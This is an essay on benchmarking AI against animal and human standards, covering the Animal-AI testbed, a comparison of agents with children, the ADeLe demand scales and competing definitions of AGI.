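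The organisers used a diagonal line to separate the agents they considered relatively general from the rest. Only the winner, Trrrrr, and the runner-up, ironbar, fell on the general side, so they did not take the top two places by excelling in only a few categories.

The plot is only a rough guide. The hand-coded agent also came close to the diagonal, despite scoring zero in three categories. An agent that fails everything has no spread, so the measure is only useful for comparing agents with similar averages. Some categories are also harder than others, which creates spread even when an agent's abilities are fairly uniform. The programme's 2021 generality metric instead measures spread across levels of difficulty.

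### Children take the tests

The organisers had assumed that people would find these tasks easy. To check, Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues turned 40 of them into an online game and compared 52 children aged six to ten with 30 agents from the competition (*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, 2022). The children earned 61% of the available points on average and the agents 34%. Children and agents did not differ significantly in simple food retrieval or simple choices, but the children did better in the other eight groups of tasks. Every task was solved by at least six children.

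The agents Trrrrr and ironbar both ran into a transparent barrier and kept pushing towards the food behind it. In another test, Trrrrr got past a Y-shaped fence when the food was inside the Y, but failed when the agent and the food swapped places. This suggests that Trrrrr had not learned to make detours in general.

But the comparison was unequal. The children had twice as long for each task and could learn from one task to the next. The agents received exact readings of their speed, which may explain why the top two agents beat the average child at some tasks in the dark. The children played at home, where someone may have helped them. Their results were also linked to how often they played joystick games, while age made little difference.

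The children did badly at simulated string-pulling, though infants can do the task with real objects at about 42 weeks. The game has no "pull" action, so players had to push one end of a large hook or reverse into it, and they often couldn't see the whole scene. An eight-year-old who fails this task probably understands how to pull a string, so an agent's failure at it is weak evidence that the agent doesn't understand.

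### Later agents

Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023) updated the environment and tested two learning algorithms in *The Animal-AI Environment*. One was Dreamer-v3, which learns a model of its world and had set records in Minecraft, and the other was a standard version of PPO. Both had a large advantage over the 2019 entrants, because they practised on one version of each of the 300 tasks before taking all 900 tests. Dreamer-v3 would still have come only 25th out of 64 in the competition. A new hand-coded agent would have come 27th, an agent that moved at random would have come 60th, and PPO would have come 61st.

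The winning agent, Trrrrr, also used PPO, but in a customised version. It trained for 70 million steps, compared with 25 million for the lower-ranked PPO agent, in practice arenas that its developer kept improving. Ironbar, another customised PPO agent, came second with only 20 million steps, so the amount of training can't fully explain the difference. The ranking evidently reflects the developer's skill at training as well as the algorithm, so a low place for one version of PPO is weak evidence about what PPO can learn.

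*A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) later tested three language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on the 40 tasks that the children had played. The models received a picture of the arena and replied with short scripts, such as "turn 90 degrees and go forward ten units". They passed some of the easiest tests and very few of the harder ones. The children did clearly better, and the models never beat the ten best agents from the competition. Adding a worked example to the instructions made no notable difference on the first three levels.

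The controls probably account for some of this. A model saw only one picture after each script, so if it turned right round it could miss food at its side. It often lined itself up almost correctly and then rolled just past the food. It also had at most 30 scripts per test, a limit that neither the children nor the earlier agents faced. Mecattaf and colleagues accept that steering may have been harder than the reasoning some tests were meant to measure. The three models are now more than two years old, and there seem to be no published results for their successors on the testbed.

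Newer models have been tested on other tasks modelled on animal experiments. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) turned nine classic rodent experiments into maps made of text characters. The models had to discover the goal of each task from rewards alone. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 86.7% of trials, above a rodent reference of 78.9%. It solved every trial of a radial maze, while the best of the smaller, openly available models solved only 10%.

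This doesn't show that the model matches a rat at the same task, because Bugaud estimated the rodent figure from published studies that used different procedures and measures of success. The mismatch is particularly clear in the water maze, where a real rat has to learn the location of a platform hidden under the water, while the text map marks it with a symbol. A simple route-finding program that heads for any visible goal passes that test every time. Scores also depend heavily on the interface. Changing settings such as how many moves a model makes at once, or how much of its history it receives, raised one model's score from 20% to 57%.

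*Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments*, which is not based on animal research, reported a less encouraging result in November 2026. Three models, including Claude Opus 4.8, attempted 50 mazes without being told the rules. They succeeded in 6 of 150 attempts. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different models and very different tasks. But they do show that we can infer little about how well a model explores unfamiliar worlds in general from its score on one set of mazes.

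### Are animals a better yardstick?

One objection is that psychologists disagree about what animal tests measure. Voudouris and colleagues acknowledged in the child study that the nature of the abilities behind them is "hotly contested". If nobody is sure what a crow's success shows, we can't conclude much from an agent's success at a copy of the task. This weakens claims such as the one in the 2019 announcement that solving a whole category would demonstrate "real cognitive capacities comparable to those found in animals". The objection matters less when the tests are used to rule out particular shortcuts. An agent that keeps pushing against a transparent wall has a specific weakness, whichever theory of animal minds is right.

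The arena is also a poor copy of an animal's world. It has no smells, and the agent has one eye, no limbs and no need to keep itself alive. The organisers chose a simple body so that clumsiness would not hide other abilities, but string-pulling shows that a simple body can hide them too. Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz have since built the Articulated Animal AI Environment, which gives the agent limbs. This allows more natural movement, but the agent has more to learn before a test can reveal its other abilities.

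A more basic gap is the lack of animals. Although the project is meant to widen the standard beyond humans, the published results on the testbed so far compare agents only with one another and with children. The case for the testbed relies on many species being able to solve such tasks, but the evidence for this comes from physical versions. In 2020 the organisers reported that they were working on direct comparisons between animals, agents and humans. Animals could probably take part, since chimpanzees have learned to find fruit in a different virtual world.

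The organisers did not reject the human standard as a goal either. Their 2020 paper presents animal tasks as a "natural stepping stone" towards "more complex human-like general intelligence". This suggests a single scale with animals below humans, which is odd because Hernández-Orallo, who co-wrote the paper, objects to such a scale elsewhere. The tests don't depend on that scale, because an agent's score on a detour task is the same whatever one thinks AI should aim for.

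Human judgement did affect the order of the tasks, however. In the child study, Voudouris and colleagues call the ten levels of difficulty "somewhat arbitrary and anthropocentric". The children's average scores fell steeply from the first level to the last, as the researchers had expected. The agents' average scores showed no significant trend, and the agents did worse on some of the supposedly easy obstacle tasks than on several later levels.

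## Is the human yardstick still needed to measure today's AI?

The Animal-AI arena suits agents that move around, but the AI systems most people now use are language models, which mainly read and write text. For these, the Cambridge group's main alternative to a human standard is ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced it in a 2025 preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, and *Nature* published the study in 2026. The authors include Hernández-Orallo, Cheke and Burden, and researchers from Microsoft and Princeton.

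They wanted to fix a weakness of ordinary test scores. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, scored 79.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems. A user can't tell from this score whether the model will solve a particular problem, even an obviously easy one, and the score poorly predicts how the model will do on other mathematics tests.

### Measuring the question as well as the model

ADeLe rates every test question on 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how long it takes, which make a question harder without requiring more ability. A model is less likely to have seen an unusual question during training. Ten easy sums marked as a single question are harder to get right than one, though the arithmetic is no more advanced.

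Each scale has a rubric that describes the levels from 0 (no demand) to 5+, with three sample questions for each level. A story that tests whether the reader can follow someone's false belief might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in existing tests. Five people also rated a sample, and the average agreement between their consensus ratings and GPT-4o's was 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. But the five had co-written the study, so this is weaker evidence that outsiders would read the rubrics the same way.

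The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models. To find a model's ability on one scale, they plotted its success rate at each level of demand, using only questions on which no other demand was higher. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower that percentage to below 40%, but the ability score would still be 4.3.

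A model's 18 scores together form its ability profile. Zhou and colleagues illustrate its use with a simplified example, in which a system has four abilities at levels (1, 2, 4, 2) and a question makes demands of (0, 4, 1, 0) on them. The system has more than enough of the first, third and fourth abilities, but it has only level 2 of the second, where the question requires level 4. They therefore predict failure and can identify the cause. Comparing averages would have wrongly suggested success, because the system's average ability is 2.25 and the question's average demand is only 1.25. Raising the second ability to 4 would give the system about an even chance, because the method defines ability as the level of demand at which a system succeeds about half the time.

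The profiles of the 15 models also showed that larger models knew more. Models trained to reason step by step were better at logic and mathematics, and also at picking out relevant information and understanding other minds, though this last finding relies on only about 300 questions.

### How well it predicts

For each language model, the researchers trained a small program, called an assessor, to predict from a question's demand levels whether the model would answer correctly. They compared this assessor with two others, one that used a numerical summary of the words in the question and one that was a language model fine-tuned on the full text.

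The table shows how well each assessor separated successes from failures, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the stronger ones. The score is the chance that an assessor gives a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1.

| Questions to predict | Demand levels | Word summary | Fine-tuned model |
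|---|---|---|---|
| Same tasks as in training | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| New tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| New benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

On familiar tasks, predictions based on the demand levels were no more accurate than the fine-tuned model's. But training took only four seconds on a laptop processor, while the fine-tuned model needed 300 hours on a graphics chip. The demand-level predictions were more accurate on unfamiliar material, where a user most needs a prediction. On new benchmarks, their probabilities of success differed from the actual success rates by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model.

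But the demand levels' advantage in telling successes from failures almost disappeared for OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study. On new benchmarks, the demand levels scored 0.710 for o1 and the fine-tuned model scored 0.704. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker results for such models partly to a shortage of very hard questions. Because o1 already answered 84% of the whole set correctly, the same questions would reveal less about the stronger models released since.

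### Where the levels come from

Zhou and colleagues call their scales "absolute" because a model's score does not depend on which other models take the test. This addresses Hernández-Orallo's old complaint about measuring difficulty by how many test-takers fail, but the spacing of the levels is still based on a human population.

The researchers began with the knowledge scales, whose five levels correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. They used figures on how many people reach each stage to estimate that about one person in 10^(L−1) could answer a question at level L, or one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. They then applied this rule of thumb to all 18 scales, so that level 4 ability would be about as rare in logic as in chemistry.

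Human psychology also influenced the choice of scales. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) trace the cognitive scales to research on humans, animals and AI. They acknowledge that all such lists of abilities are "culture-laden", partly because people have to be able to understand them. The team left out some standard human categories, including working memory and processing speed, because they reveal little about machines. Yet the scale for length is based on the time a fully competent person would need.

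ADeLe uses human units but sets no human pass mark. Hernández-Orallo and his co-authors make a useful comparison with horsepower. An engineer can state the power of a light bulb in horsepower without asking whether the bulb has reached the level of a horse.

A unit should be the same size wherever it is used, but the steps on these scales may not be. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) tested the rule of thumb that each step up any scale makes success ten times rarer. They took questions that people had already answered, including some from the international school tests PISA and TIMSS, and used language models to estimate how the whole world's population would do. They estimated that each step made success about 32 times rarer for length, 17 times for attention and 5 times for knowledge, but made almost no difference for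 comprehension and spatial reasoning.

This makes it risky to say that a model at level 4 in comprehension and level 3 in attention is better at comprehension than at attention. The prediction in the four-ability example is safer because it only compares an ability with a demand on the same scale.

The estimates are uncertain. To check them, the researchers gave language models one subgroup's results on a test, such as those of the younger participants, and asked the models to predict the results for everyone who took it. On a set of reasoning questions, the predictions were off by only 3 or 4 percentage points. On TIMSS they were off by 12 to 16 points, and they matched the pattern of real results less closely than the subgroup's own unadjusted scores did. Estimates for the whole world extrapolate much further, and there are no real results to check them against.

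Hernández-Orallo co-wrote this paper, so it makes his present view clearer. He and his co-authors write, "We do not argue that humans should not be used as a reference." They object to comparing AI with a single "average person" or "expert", a standard often based on whichever graduate students were available. They prefer to report what share of humanity could succeed at each level.

### A well-educated adult

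Other researchers think a single human reference point can work if they carefully define which humans and which tasks they mean. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They choose the tasks using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of mental abilities that psychologists drew up from more than a century of human test results.

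The test has ten components, each worth 10% of the total, and only a system that scores 100% counts as AGI. It leaves out physical skills and specialised professional knowledge. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 out of 10 for reasoning about new problems, and zero for storing new long-term memories. These scores are now out of date, but they show how uneven a model's abilities can be.

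Zhou and colleagues left two of the ten components, working memory and speed, out of ADeLe. A test of how closely a machine matches an educated adult should include them. When the goal is to predict whether the machine will answer a question correctly, there is reason to include them only if they improve the predictions.

The scale also stops at the human level. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so AI's achievements in the subject since then could not raise the mathematics score.

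Hendrycks and colleagues justify the human standard by calling humans the only existing example of general intelligence. Shevlin and colleagues would disagree, since they credited many animals with general intelligence in their 2019 essay. But humans are at least the clearest example of a mind with very broad abilities, and that may be reason enough to start with them.

Critics reply that humans are neither uniform nor fully general. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that people differ too much in culture, education and access to tools to form a single standard, and that their skills fit the fairly narrow range of tasks they have adapted to. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) adds that a definition concerned only with humans cannot be called general. The point about variety is weaker against Hendrycks and colleagues, who specify an educated adult.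 The objections to the word "general" are sound, but their test would work just as well under another name, and they already say it is about "human-level AI".

### Has general intelligence already arrived?

In a 2026 essay in *Nature*, Chen and colleagues also rejected anthropocentric bias, but they concluded that machines already have general intelligence. As Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports, they argue that no single test can settle whether a person or machine has general intelligence, and that the evidence has to accumulate. Some models now perform about as well as human experts, and we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. They think it is unfair to demand more of a machine. They also reply to objections that language models lack agency or a sense of self, or make things up.

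However, we have a good reason to demand more evidence about machines than about people, so the higher standard need not be a prejudice in favour of humans. We need little evidence about a person because we know so much about people in general. Someone who passes a hard exam can almost certainly also hold a conversation and learn the way to a new office. We can't assume this about a machine, as we saw with the simple program that did well on IQ tests.

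Today's models have passed a far wider range of tests than that program did, so this doesn't show that Chen and colleagues are wrong. But two people could agree about everything a model can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because definitions of AGI differ. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) sorts these definitions into families. One requires a system to match or exceed human performance on most cognitive tasks. Another, represented by OpenAI's charter, requires highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

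### Why people still ask about the human level

The practical case for the human yardstick is about AI's effect on work. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd accepts that current AI is superhuman in some ways and subhuman in others, and does not think it has reached AGI. But Todd argues that the human level matters because an AI with narrower abilities than a person's is a tool that makes workers more productive, while an AI that could do almost everything a person can do would be more like an addition to the workforce.

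People also need human comparisons to make sense of a score. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* notes that a capability score of 2.54 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro means little by itself, so the post ties such scores to levels of human expertise. Without some such link, it would be hard to tell a government or an employer when to expect AI to overtake human experts.

Uneven abilities make a single threshold much less useful for this purpose. Romero and colleagues report that specialists average about 70% on a set of PhD-level science questions, while the best models score 85–88%. Those models exceed the human level on that test, but their scores don't show whether they could run a laboratory. A job usually requires several abilities, and, as in the four-ability example, one weakness can cause failure.

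A stricter threshold, requiring every ability to be at least at the human level, would be more informative, because a system that passed it could probably do most intellectual work. The 100% mark set by Hendrycks and colleagues is close to this threshold. But AI could transform a profession long before its weakest ability reached the human level, if the profession didn't need that ability. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation.

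The unevenness also complicates some forecasts. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that predictions of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves faster and faster, sometimes assume that all intelligences can be ranked in a single order. If they can't, there is no single quantity to grow exponentially. Forecasters can still compare AI with people in one field at a time, which is usually more useful for questions about jobs or expert work.

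### The 2019 forecast, seven years on

Shevlin and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the next decade would be crucial in showing whether bigger networks and adjustments to existing methods could lead to general intelligence. As of late 2026, AI has proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. It can often complete programming work that would take a skilled programmer a full day, and it carries out part of the research at the companies that build it. A single general-purpose model can work in all three fields, so it is much closer than AlphaGo to general intelligence as the essay defined it.

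The results favour the more optimistic of the essay's two possibilities, though size alone does not explain them. Zhou and colleagues compared the two largest models in each of two families and found that the larger was only marginally more capable. Training models to reason step by step had improved logic and mathematics more. The essay had allowed for this kind of adjustment to existing models, which did not require a new theory of the brain.

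The essay's standard, however, was the flexibility of animals, and the evidence that AI meets it is mixed. The essay proposed testing whether a system retains what it learns, and in 2025 GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Language models also had uneven results on rodent-style tests and mazes that involve exploring unfamiliar surroundings.

Progress in mathematics also creates a problem for ADeLe's human units. Zhou and colleagues plan to extend the scales to level 10 and beyond. By their rule of thumb, about one person in a billion, or roughly eight people alive today, could answer a question at level 10, and fewer than one could at level 11. When AI proves conjectures that no mathematician had managed to prove, the human success rate is zero for all of them, so it can't be used to compare their difficulty.
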